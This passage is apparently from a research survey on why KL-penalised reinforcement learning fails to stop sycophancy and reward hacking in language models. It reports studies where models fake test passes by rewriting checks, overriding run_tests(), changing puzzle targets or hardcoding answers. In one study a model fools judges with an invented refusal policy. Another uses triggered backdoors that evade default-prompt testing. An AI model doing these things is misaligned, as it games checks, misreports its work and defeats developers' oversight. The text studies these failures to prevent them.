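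A modest change in weights could reverse the direction of training. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal puts correction ahead by 0.1, the user signal puts agreement ahead by 0.4, and the user signal has 10% of the weight. Correction is then ahead by 0.05 overall. Raising the user signal's weight to 30% puts agreement ahead by 0.05. At β = 0.05, with a reference policy that agrees 30% of the time, the optimal agreement rate rises from 14% to 54%. OpenAI has published neither its weights nor its reward gaps. OpenAI's account of the episode also doesn't mention a KL penalty, so the episode is evidence about how reward signals can favour agreement, but not about how well a penalty restrains it.

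The people who gave the thumbs ratings had also written the prompts. Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophantic rewards, but this case can't confirm their conjecture because so many things changed at once.

Lambert argues in *Lecture 9* that the user signal overpowered the primary rewards, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to increase. Agreement would have been easy to increase even under a KL penalty, because it adds so little divergence.

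OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. The trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it shared a bias with the new reward signal and was poorly suited to revealing that bias.

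### How often do reward models favour agreement?

To measure how often the gap is positive, Shapira and colleagues used questions from several factual benchmarks, rewritten to pressure the model. In one version, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In another, the model has already answered and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses by instructing a model to support the user's position, and 64 correcting responses by instructing it to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored every response.

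Responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across all three reward models and the benchmarks, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

These figures are only a rough guide to what happens in training. The two sets of instructions may also have produced responses in different styles, and a reward model might reward an encouraging tone rather than agreement itself. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or tone. They also note that commercial developers often use much larger reward models. Some of the prompts are also a poor fit for a study of false beliefs, such as one that asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

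The researchers checked whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. They divided the prompts into those where agreement had the higher average score and those where correction did. For each prompt, they sampled N responses from a separate supervised fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As N grew, the selected response was sycophantic more often on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less often on the others.

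Shapira and colleagues prove a matching theorem for best-of-N, which has no β. Agreement rises if agreeing responses are overrepresented among the reference policy's highest-scoring outputs. The same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses, so the direction in which the two groups moved is unsurprising. The experiment still shows that a gap measured on responses written on instruction carries over to responses that another model writes without such instruction.

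A version of the 8-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the supervised version across the full set of prompts. This agrees with the theory, but it is a single comparison between two existing models. Shapira and colleagues did not train models at different values of β, so they tested whether sycophancy increases but not how much of the increase a KL penalty prevents.

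### When the reward favours correction

The same measurements imply that the reward favoured correction on 60 to 70% of the prompts, so optimisation should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts. Sharma and colleagues had already seen this happen when they used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among up to 32 responses from an earlier model. The chosen responses were less likely to be swayed by the user's stated belief and less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong author for a poem.

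During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model began to repeat such mistakes more often, and its feedback on users' work depended more on whether the user liked the work. The two procedures used the same reward model but started from different models. This may partly explain the opposite results, because the covariance depends on both which responses the starting model tends to write and how they score. Sharma and colleagues leave the question open.

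Even when optimisation reduces sycophancy, it may leave much of it in place. In another test, the Claude 2 reward model picked the best of 4,096 responses from a model that had been told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the reward model's picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

A more recent study, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), found that preference training has only a small effect on sycophancy overall. The study tested three open model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. It used one benchmark on giving up correct answers under pressure, one on agreeing with opinions and one on personal advice. Sycophancy was largely present before preference training began. Preference training raised it in four of the nine comparisons, by an average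 of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. On the first benchmark, which is the closest of the three to endorsing false beliefs, sycophancy fell by more than five points in two families and rose by 3.3 in the third.

This is good evidence against the common claim that human feedback is the main source of sycophancy, but weaker evidence against the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, because an average over many prompts can hide large changes in both directions. Suppose the reference policy agrees 30% of the time on every prompt, and β is 0.05. If agreement earns 0.15 more reward than correction on 35% of prompts and 0.15 less on the rest, the optimal policy agrees 90% of the time on the first group and 2% on the second. The overall rate rises only from 30% to 33%. Yang and colleagues report rates for whole benchmarks and topics, so their results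 cannot show whether something similar happened in the models they tested.

They also found signs of a bias in the preference data. In all three families, the preferred responses produced more of an internal activity pattern associated with sycophancy than the rejected ones. They identified the pattern by comparing a model's internal activity when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed, then measured how strongly each training example produced that difference. The pattern is an indirect measure, and it tended to be stronger in text with words such as "glad" and "fun", so it may partly reflect a cheerful tone.

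One of their results is hard to attribute to raters. The largest increase in sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning, 11.7 points on the opinion benchmark, came in OLMo 3's final training stage, which used verifiable rewards. The closed-form optimum treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one kind of task can change its behaviour on another. A reward gap measured on sycophancy prompts would not predict such a change.

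### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward. They require that on prompts with a false belief, the trained model must agree no more often than the reference policy does. Of all the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that developers can obtain it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every response that endorses the false belief. With β as the penalty strength,

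λ = β × log(m_agree / m_correct),

or zero if that would be negative.

If the reward favours every agreeing response by the same amount, λ equals that amount. In the example, subtracting 0.15 from the reward for agreement makes agreement and correction equally rewarding, and the optimal agreement rate falls from 90% back to 30%. The subtraction does not change the ranking among agreeing responses or among corrections, so training still encourages whatever else the reward favours, such as clear writing. On prompts where the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and training is unchanged.

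The correction never reduces agreement below the reference level. If the reference policy endorses a misconception 90% of the time, the corrected optimum does too, so it inherits the sycophancy. A larger λ would reduce agreement further, but the resulting policy would no longer be the closest one to the result of ordinary training.

Finding a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value for all of them. This value keeps only the average agreement rate at or below the reference level, which is a much weaker guarantee. In the mixed example above, where the average rose from 30% to 33%, a λ of about 0.03 is enough to bring it back to 30%. The model would still agree 83% of the time on the prompts where the reward favours agreement, because its frequent corrections on other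 prompts would lower the average.

Either version also requires information that developers may not have: which prompts contain a false belief, and whether a response endorses it. To detect endorsement, Shapira and colleagues suggest using another language model as a judge, or a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. They warn that people often imply their views without stating them, that neutrality is hard to distinguish from mild endorsement, and that a model trained against a detector may learn to exploit its errors. For instance, a response could avoid explicit endorsement while leaving the user just as convinced.

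Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction end to end. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic, and they expect sycophancy to be fairly easy to reduce with a reliable detector. They leave for future experiments whether their minimal correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder penalty would.

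## Why are fake test passes cheap for a coding model?

Before reinforcement learning, models often agree with a user's mistake but fake test passes much less often, sometimes in fewer than one response in 1,000. But a fake pass can earn the full reward, and the KL penalty for always hacking grows only with the logarithm of the hack's rarity, so training can make even a rare hack routine with only a small penalty.

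A test is a short piece of code that runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Developers turn a test suite into a reward by running the model's program against the tests, typically giving a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The reward depends only on the test results, so anything that produces passing results earns as much as a correct program.

### Tampering and hardcoding

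A model can fake a pass by tampering with the check. If it can edit the test file, it can replace the comparison with a line that always reports success. Sometimes it doesn't need access to the file. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, told a model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its answer. Because of a loophole in their environment, if the model defined its own function with that name, the new function replaced the real one. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, studied other tricks, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests run.

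A model can also hardcode answers to the tests it can see, without changing the check. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) shows a program for a grid-colouring problem that returns a stored number for three particular grid sizes and zero for every other size. A program with an accidental bug may also pass weak tests, but it isn't written to exploit them.

### A single number can be the whole exploit

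Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach 57. One model tried three sums that didn't work and settled on an expression equal to 175. It then passed the check by changing the target in the puzzle file from 57 to 175. Everything before that edit reads like an ordinary failed attempt, which the reference policy could easily have written. Most of the KL divergence would therefore come from the few tokens that change the target.

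In the run_tests() environment, Qwen3-4B tried to replace the evaluation function in 0.09% of responses before training. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, it did so in about 93%, and in 79% it passed only its own version of the tests. Going from 0.09% to 93% requires a KL divergence of at least 6.3 nats, which is a total penalty of 0.06 points at β = 0.01.

That penalty depends on the combined probability of every version of the hack, which is hard to measure. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt with GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, on coding problems that hinted at a flaw in the checker. At the first checkpoint, the model exploited the flaw in about 0.03% of responses, an estimate based on only a few successes. The researchers also estimated this rate by starting the model off with reasoning that leads to exploits and correcting for how improbable that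 reasoning was. The second estimate was about 100,000 times too low. A developer who relied on it would calculate a KL penalty of 19.6 nats for always hacking, instead of 8.1.

The estimate was wrong because many different texts lead to a hack, and the most likely ones looked innocent. Of 56 exploits at a slightly later checkpoint, 62.5% came with reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". Measuring the probability of one example exploit didn't help either, because it predicted which exploits would become common only about as well as chance. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning for these experiments, so they are evidence about how to measure the KL penalty on a hack, not about how reinforcement learning responds to that penalty.

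### How about 190 bad examples seeded a hack

Countdown-Code makes it possible to measure hacking exactly. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the checking function, and returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned files pass the returned check. Khalifa and colleagues also test the returned expression against the original puzzle, but never use that result in training. A response that passes the returned check but fails the original puzzle is a hack.

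They first trained eight off-the-shelf models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, directly with GRPO. Only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, although they had the same loophole.

The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on example solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before reinforcement learning. That model occasionally tampered with the check when it could not solve a puzzle. Following common practice, the researchers kept only the examples that passed the tests, which removed honest failures but kept hacks that passed. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples, or roughly 190, were hacks.

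Hack rates were still close to zero after fine-tuning, but in some models they climbed within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of the time when it always chose the most probable token, and 85% of the time with ordinary sampling. Qwen3-8B also came to hack often, but the rate for Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and the rates for two smaller models stayed below 20%.

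To check whether the bad examples were responsible for the hacking, the researchers removed them and repeated the same training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero, and by the end the model was solving about 78% of the puzzles without hacking. They ran this control on only one model, but it is strong evidence that the examples, and not fine-tuning in general, had made the hack available.

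The KL formula gives one reason why so few examples could matter. A model that reproduced the mix of examples exactly would hack 1.2% of the time. A policy that always hacks would have a KL divergence of 4.4 nats from that model, compared with 9.2 nats if the hack started at one in 10,000. Developers usually use the fine-tuned model as the reference policy, so the KL penalty also discourages changes to whatever habits the model picked up from the examples. The divergence may be smaller on hard puzzles, where o4-mini was more likely to cheat. If all the hacks came from the hardest tenth of the puzzles, the rate there would be 12% and the divergence only 2.1 nats.

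In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that were hacks. Three small models started hacking later with a 5% share than with 10% or 20%. One of them eventually hacked about 80% of the time at all three shares. The other two levelled off at about 19% and 40% with the 5% share, but reached 45–52% with the larger shares. Going from 5% to 20% reduces the KL divergence needed to always hack by just 1.4 nats. The lasting differences suggest that these runs stopped well short of their optimum, or that something other than the KL penalty held them back.

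The examples may also have influenced which hack the model learned. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the checking function. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. But the two models also differ in size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples.

Khalifa and colleagues list their GRPO settings but give no KL coefficient. Their experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning data can introduce a hack, but without the coefficient they don't show how well a penalty of known strength would have limited it.

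### The habit spreads to other coding tasks

Khalifa and colleagues also tested three of the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, then judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had hardcoded its answers. Its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

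| Model | Hack rate before fine-tuning | Hack rate after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

The third model, Qwen3-8B, hacked in 3% of these solutions after fine-tuning and in 17% after reinforcement learning. On LeetCode problems, which are harder, the final rates were 10–14%.

The models had learned to tamper with checks on Countdown-Code, but on HumanEval they mostly hardcoded answers. They seem to have picked up a broader tendency to try to pass the tests rather than solve the task. As with OLMo 3's rise in sycophancy, training on one kind of task changed behaviour on another. A developer who calculated the KL penalty for a hack only on the training problems would therefore miss its effect on other tasks.

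### Documents, prompts and hard problems

A model can learn about a hack without seeing anyone perform it. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, fine-tuned four models on about 70,000 invented news articles, papers and blog posts that described ways to cheat on coding tests. This taught the models about the hacks but mostly didn't make them hack more often. Both Olmo models did learn to hack during reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but neither GPT-OSS model did. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), which used the same approach, all four models learned to hack, even though the training prompt never mentioned hacking.

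The documents may have raised the hack's probability while leaving it too low to detect in an ordinary sample. An increase from one in a million to one in 10,000 would reduce the KL divergence required for always hacking by 4.6 nats, yet a test of 1,000 responses would probably find no hacks before or after.

A prompt that describes a loophole can also lower the KL penalty for using it, because the reference policy receives the same prompt and may become more likely to use the loophole too. Golechha and colleagues described the hacks in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. The models still learned to hack at most of the penalty strengths tried, which ranged from 0 to 0.02. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it.

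Difficulty matters partly because models cheat more when they are stuck, as o4-mini's examples suggest. It also makes honest solutions rarer, so hacks make up a larger share of the responses that pass. Suppose the reference policy hacks once in 10,000 responses and solves the problem honestly 20% of the time. At β = 0.05, with a reward gap of 1 between passing and failing, the optimal policy hacks only 0.05% of the time. If the reference policy solves the problem honestly just once in 1,000 responses, the optimal hack rate is 9%. If it never does, the rate is 99.998%.

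Golechha and colleagues saw more consistent hacking after they switched to harder problems, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the time. But some attempts to produce hacking fail even when loopholes are available. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI reports that it was harder than expected to get models to hack through reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected that Qwen3 models that learn to hack one problem don't readily hack others. Qwen3 models did learn to hack in several of the other experiments, so the environment probably matters as much as the model family.

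### Does a more common hack take over sooner?

If only the KL penalty mattered, a hack that starts out more common should take over sooner. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this in a simple setting. The company asked a one-billion-parameter model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. It trained the model for 100 steps in a separate run for each word.

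| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Cost of always using it | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0.2 nats | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 2.5 nats | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 4.2 nats | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 5.4 nats | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 5.8 nats | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 6.4 nats | over 100 |

The order exactly matches the KL each word adds, but the time does not rise in proportion. "Tuesday" adds only 0.6 nats more than "copper" but took more than twice as long. With 128 stories per step, the model would at first use "Tuesday" about once every five steps, so for a long time there was little to reward. The rarest words' starting rates are also uncertain, because all the percentages fit a sample of 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" would have appeared just once.

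Deng and colleagues found that the pattern does not hold in more realistic coding runs. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems, in 325 runs covering 33 training recipes. A recipe specifies the starting model, the choice and order of problems, and settings such as the learning rate. Most runs used the run_tests() loophole. The other 20 runs rewarded programs for passing the examples shown in the prompt. The prompt in those runs asked for "the most minimalist" code that would pass the examples, so some of the hardcoding may have been a clumsy attempt to follow instructions.

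Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. A model that hacked more often before training could take substantially longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. Onset timing also varied widely for the same starting model under different training recipes. Onset tended to come earlier with more responses per problem, presumably because the model found the hack sooner. It also tended to come earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrated hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions were left to compete with the hack.

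The order of the problems alone had a large effect on when hacking began. Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that learns from completed runs how a reward on one problem changes behaviour on others. They used it to choose four problem orders. In real training with these orders, hacking began on average 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders.

Onset also varies by chance between runs of the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of five more, the average error was 23.5%. SimHack, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, had an error of 11.3%. Both methods had no error on one of the eight recipes. This would happen if most of its runs never reached onset, because the researchers record such runs as reaching it at the final step.

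These runs used a very weak KL penalty, with β usually at 0.001 and never above 0.01. For a similar loophole, the 0.09% starting rate of Wong and colleagues implies a KL divergence of 7.0 nats for a policy that always hacks. If the same held here, the penalty would be 0.007 points at the usual β and 0.07 at the highest, while a pass earned 3 points. GRPO standardises rewards, but when a group contains only two reward values, they still differ by at least 2 after standardisation. The penalty was therefore too small to stop the hack in any of these recipes, and the differences in onset must have come mostly from the course of training.

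A hack's KL divergence from the reference policy can help a developer judge whether the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the reward from hacking, but it is a poor guide to when the hack will take over. Even the hack rate during training can mislead. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) combined the current hack rate with a probe of how far a model had internalised the proxy reward. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but scored high on the probe had a hack rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already hacked 15–30% of the time but scored low.

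### Where the closed-form optimum goes wrong

Two results conflict more directly with the closed-form optimum. At that optimum, a correct answer is never less likely than under the reference policy, because it earns the highest reward available. In Countdown-Code, however, some models stopped solving puzzles honestly as they learned to hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hack rate of 96%, which leaves at most 4% for honest solutions. Wong and colleagues also saw correct answers decline late in some runs.

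The other result comes from the runs that rewarded programs for passing visible examples. Before training, a program that passed only those examples was usually a genuine but faulty attempt, and clear hardcoding was much rarer. Both kinds of program earned the same reward when they passed, so the optimum would keep their ratio unchanged, but hardcoding came to dominate.

Both results probably again occur because training on one problem changes behaviour on others. An honest solution is useful mainly on its own problem, whereas the same act of tampering works on every problem. Each reward for tampering therefore makes it more likely on all problems, including those the model could already solve. Similarly, hardcoding passes the examples reliably, while a faulty attempt passes them only by luck. SimHack's success at predicting onset supports this explanation, because the simulator models how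 the effect of rewarding a hack on one problem spreads to others. The easiest hack to learn may therefore be the one that works on the most problems, even if another hack is more common at the start.

### Hack rates in models that use tools

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, the newest being Claude Opus 4.5. The models could run commands and edit files as they cleaned data, searched logs, sped up programs or reconstructed damaged datasets. Fixed rules flagged exploits in each run's records. In a manual check, Thaman disagreed with three of 50 flags and found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs.

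The benchmark also counts other exploits, such as reading answers from a file that the grader left in the workspace. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the script that checked submissions, which never loaded the trained model. It then submitted an empty model file and three invented scores, which again took very little text.

The table compares five of the models on standard tasks and on harder versions with the same loopholes.

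| Model | Exploit rate on standard tasks | Exploit rate on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1-Zero from the same pretrained model, using mainly supervised fine-tuning for V3 and only reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. R1-Zero's much higher exploit rate is consistent with reinforcement learning encouraging exploits, but all of the training after pretraining differed, so Thaman treats the comparison as observational. If a reference policy had V3's exploit rate, a trained model could reach R1-Zero's with a KL divergence of as little as 0.31 nats. However, V3 was not R1-Zero's reference policy, and Thaman evaluated only finished models, so the benchmark can't show what a KL penalty did during their training.

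The very low rates are less certain than they look. Thaman describes ten six-step instances of each task type, so a single exploit would be well over 1% of that type's observations. Yet V3's reported rates by type are all between 0.4% and 0.8%, below what a single exploit would produce. An error of that size would not close the large gap between V3 and R1-Zero.

The harder tasks had more data, tighter limits and more distractions, but the same shortcuts. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. For models that started near zero, the increases are too small to be statistically reliable on their own, but the pattern across the group is unlikely to be chance. A reference policy that looks safe on easy problems may therefore hack often enough on hard ones that the exploit incurs little KL penalty.

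## Does a stronger penalty or a different distance measure stop cheap hacks?

The coding experiments above mostly used a weak KL penalty, with β at 0.02 or below. If the reward for a hack has an upper limit, a large enough β will make the penalty exceed that reward, but it will also hold back any honest skill that starts out equally rare. Only experiments can show whether some value of β stops the hacks and still lets the model learn. The results of two studies from 2026 differ on this question.

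### A judge that models fooled at every penalty strength

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models using rewards from a language-model judge. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open OpenAI model, as the gold-standard judge, scoring responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate those scores and used the smaller models' scores as the proxy reward. In this setting, a policy is hacking when its score from the small judge rises while its score from the gold-standard judge falls.

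Some of the small judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, and others gave the score directly. Every policy trained with a direct-scoring judge was hacking severely by the end, and most reached the maximum score of 9 from the small judge. Larger judges delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. The largest direct-scoring judge, with 14 billion parameters, agreed closely with the gold standard on ordinary responses (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so its accuracy on typical text was little help in predicting the errors that the policy would learn to exploit.

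The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against this judge with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold-standard scores showed similar hacking in all five cases. The effect of the largest β values on the training reward is less clear. The paper reports high training rewards for values "larger than 0.01", but a stronger penalty should make high rewards harder to reach, so "larger" may be a mistake for "smaller".

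As Liu and colleagues note, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found in 2022 that a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement under their own gold standard.

Even β = 0.1 may have been a weak penalty here. Because GRPO standardises the scores, a response one standard deviation above its group's average gains one point in the update, whatever the judge's scale. With a one-point reward gap and β = 0.1, the closed-form optimum would still multiply the odds of the better-scoring response by about 22,000. Liu and colleagues report scores but not divergences for these runs. The hacks may have required little divergence from the reference policy, or the penalty may have been too weak to stop even hacks that required a lot.

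The gold-standard scores of policies trained with the reasoning judges kept rising, but the Llama policy had learned to fool the gold-standard judge too. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, invented a platform policy that banned essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy in all of the 100 or so responses the researchers inspected. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged the policy's creative writing better than Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

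The reference policy would presumably almost never write an invented policy of this kind, so the KL divergence was probably large. A strong penalty might have prevented this behavior, but the researchers trained these policies without one. The episode is also a reason for caution about the five-way comparison, because that comparison measures hacking with a judge that a policy can fool.

### A KL penalty that stopped the hack and most of the learning

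In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a KL penalty that did stop a hack. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems, using the run_tests() loophole from Wong, Engels and Nanda. A response earned 3 points if it solved the problem or if its own run_tests() ran without an error, plus half a point if its code compiled. The researchers tested the models on 150 new problems under four system prompts (standing instructions that come before a user's message), including the training prompt and one that explicitly told the model not to hack.

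| Training method | Hack rate under the training prompt | Accuracy under the training prompt | Average accuracy under four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0% | 38.0% | 39.5% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 49.8% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0% | 40.7% | 40.3% |
| GRPO with the alternative penalty | 0.2% | 44.2% | 44.2% |

Without a penalty, the model solved 45.4% of the problems and hacked on 49.8%, so it hacked on nearly every problem it could not solve. It hacked more often, 53.6% of the time, under the prompt that told it not to. The ordinary KL penalty reduced hacking to zero under all four prompts. But accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's under every prompt, so the penalty also removed most of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

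The closed-form optimum does not explain why the penalty worked, because at that optimum the model should have hacked on almost every problem it could not solve. Given the 0.09% starting rate that Wong and colleagues measured, always hacking gives a KL divergence of 7.0 nats. At the stated β of 0.05, that is a penalty of 0.35 points, while a pass earned 3 points. The penalty would equal that reward at a β of about 0.43. GRPO's scaling of the rewards would change this threshold but not bring it near 0.05.

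The penalty may instead have slowed learning so much that the model never learned the hack. If each of the 200 updates used 16 responses to each of 16 problems, the model would at first have attempted the hack only about once every four updates. The accuracy results fit this explanation, because the optimum would also have raised the rate of honest solutions by far more than three points. A longer run at the same β would show whether the penalty prevents the hack or only delays it. The penalty's strength is also somewhat uncertain, since the paper gives a weight of 0.05 but attributes the result to "increasing" the weight.

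In preliminary experiments published in June 2026, UK AISI found that models learned to hack despite a KL penalty, and that their written reasoning became a less reliable guide to the hacking.

### Penalising changes under a different prompt

The last row of the table shows the results for persona-preserving regularisation (PPR), which Zhao and colleagues designed to stop unwanted behaviour from spreading between prompts. They suggest that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, and that this persona also influences its behaviour under other prompts. New behaviour should therefore spread widely if training changes the default persona, but stay with one prompt if training changes only a persona tied to that prompt.

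To test this idea, they fine-tuned 120 models on examples of four behaviours, using 15 different prompts for each behaviour. Before training, they measured how much each prompt's effect on the model's internal activity differed from the default prompt's. When the difference was larger, the learned behaviour tended to stay more closely tied to its training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They say the measure can help identify which of several prompts will spread a behaviour more, but does not predict how far it will spread.

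PPR therefore applies the penalty under the default prompt. In the LeetCode experiment, the model earned its rewards under a prompt that described it as an expert Python programmer, and PPR placed no KL penalty on those responses. PPR also sampled responses from the current model without a system prompt and penalized their KL divergence from the starting model, with a weight w of 0.05.

With PPR, hacking almost disappeared both with and without the programmer prompt. If the network could learn a completely separate policy for each prompt, the best policy would still hack under the programmer prompt as freely as with β = 0, and would behave exactly like the starting model without it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that PPR makes the hack less likely under every prompt, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer chances to sample and reward it. Shared parameters may have helped the penalty's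 effect spread from one prompt to another, as they seemed to help a hack spread from one problem to others in the coding runs discussed earlier.

This explanation also suggests when PPR might fail. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B directly on examples of reward hacking, a version of PPR cut hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but the rate under the training prompt was 74.2%, compared with 69.0% without PPR. The examples taught the hack whether or not the model would have sampled it. If a model already hacks often enough for reinforcement learning to reward the hack regularly, as the Countdown-Code models did after seeing o4-mini's examples, PPR might similarly confine the hack to the training prompt without removing it.

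A confined hack could be hard to detect. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues deliberately used PPR to create backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with four kinds of trigger. On average, PPR reduced misbehaviour from 42% to 3% when the trigger was absent, but left it at just over 60% when the trigger was present. A developer who tested such a model only under its default prompt would probably conclude it was safe.

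The weight had little effect on hacking. Even at w = 0.01, the hacking rate stayed at or below 0.7% under the four main test prompts. Under a fifth prompt, which described the loophole and permitted its use, the rate was 7.6%. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy. After inoculation prompting, which means training with that permissive prompt and testing without it, the model still hacked in 23% to 45% of responses, and its average accuracy was slightly below the untrained model's.

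PPR's advantage over the ordinary penalty is promising but small. Average accuracy differs by about four points, or six of the 150 problems, and the one-standard-deviation ranges overlap under three of the four prompts. The paper reports PPR at four weights but the ordinary KL penalty at only one, so a weaker KL penalty might have preserved more accuracy while still suppressing the hack.

### When an extreme score makes a rare hack almost free

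The hacks discussed so far incur little KL penalty because the reference policy already uses them fairly often. An extremely rare hack can also incur little penalty if its reward is so large that the model needs to use it only occasionally. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it.

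The proxy reward is V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The important property is how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t above zero. If this fails for at least one such t, the error is light-tailed.

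Take a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, for which the probability of a score above x is 1/x² when x is at least 1. The average score is 2, and a score above one million has a probability of one in a trillion. Now suppose the trained model behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time but produces scores above one million in the other 0.1% of its responses. With the earlier formula for the least cost of a hack, the KL divergence is

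C(10⁻¹², 0.001) = 0.001 × log(10⁹) + 0.999 × log(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats.

The average reward rises from 2 to about 2,002, while the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.002 points. A user would see ordinary responses 99.9% of the time, so the true value would hardly change.

The policy can achieve the same 2,000-point rise in average reward with an even smaller KL divergence. If only one in a million of its responses scores above one billion, the divergence falls below 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, some policy can meet any reward target, however high, while staying within any divergence limit, however small.

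The closed-form optimum fails for a heavy-tailed reward because its divisor Z is infinite at every β above zero. Increasing β therefore doesn't help, and no policy is best because every policy can be improved on.

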